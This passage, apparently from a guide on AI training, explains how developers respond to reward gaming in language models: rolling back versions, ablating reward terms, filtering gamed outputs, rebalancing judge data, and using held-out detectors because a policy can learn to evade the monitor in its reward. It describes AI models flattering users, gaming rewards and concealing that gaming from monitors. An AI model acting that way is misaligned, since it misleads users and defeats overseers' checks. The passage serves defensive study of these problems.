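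The company should conclude that the new version is probably a little more accurate, that most of its score gain came from style, and that it probably misleads more customers. It shouldn't release this version for tax advice. The organized layout may still be worth keeping, so the next step is to test it separately from the confident tone.

This verdict could change with more evidence. Four times as many questions would halve the margins of error on accuracy and belief, and records of corrected tax returns would be a better measure of outcomes than repeat questions. The company might reasonably accept the same figures for a model that suggests recipes, because the stakes are lower.

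### After a finding of gaming

If the model is already in use, the fastest response is to restore the previous version. Changing the system prompt can help in the meantime, but it doesn't remove the learned behavior.

The developer then has to find which part of the reward caused the problem. This is difficult when several changes interact, as OpenAI believed they had in GPT‑4o. Suppose a developer makes two changes and measures flattery as the difference between the model's accuracy when users are right and its accuracy when they are wrong.

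| Changes included | Difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8 points |
| First only | 11 points |
| Second only | 12 points |
| Both | 30 points |

The two changes add 3 and 4 points when tested alone, which might seem acceptable, but 22 points together. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 training runs. Training with all five and then removing one at a time takes only six. In this example, removing either of the two changes eliminates most of the problem.

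Removing the faulty reward term stops training from reinforcing empty reassurance, but the model may keep producing it. If the remaining rewards don't depend on empty reassurance, further training is unlikely to make it less common. It's usually safer to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began, which is one practical reason to date the onset carefully.

The developer should also filter outputs from the affected run before using them to train other models, as OpenAI did in the goblin case. Suppose 10% of 100,000 saved answers are gamed, and a monitor detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 3.5% of the others. Filtering removes 9,000 gamed answers and 3,150 good ones, and about 1.1% of the remaining answers are still gamed. For a serious fault, it may be simpler to discard everything the policy wrote after the gaming began.

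If the judge was at fault, the developer can retrain it on pairs in which style and correctness don't go together. Suppose the training data has 10,000 pairs in which only one answer uses headings, and people preferred that answer in 7,000 of them. Adding 4,000 pairs in which the plain answer is correct and the one with headings is wrong brings the total for plain answers to 7,000 as well. The judge can then no longer use headings as a shortcut on this kind of pair. But if headings really do help readers, the new judge may undervalue them.

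The developer then needs to repeat the style and content tests with features other than headings and regrade the old checkpoints. The developer could also change the rubric during training, though Rubric Dropout only slowed the decline in quality.

Adding a successful detector to the reward can teach a policy to conceal gaming, so at least one detector should stay out of the reward, preferably one that relies on different evidence from the detectors used in training.

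Suppose a monitor used in the reward flagged 12% of answers before retraining and flags 2% afterwards. If a held-out monitor's flag rate falls only from 12% to 10%, the policy has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first monitor. If the held-out monitor's rate also falls to about 2%, gaming has probably declined, unless both monitors look for the same signs. Expert checks on answers that both monitors passed can help rule that out.

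A held-out detector also loses some of its value when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 20 retrained versions all game the reward in 5% of their answers, and a perfectly accurate detector checks 500 answers from each. By chance, the version with the fewest flags will appear to game in only about 3%. Rechecking that version on new prompts corrects this error. But if the detector misses some kinds of gaming, repeated selection will favour versions that game in those ways, and new prompts won't reveal the problem. The final check therefore needs a detector or a group of experts that played no part in training or selection.
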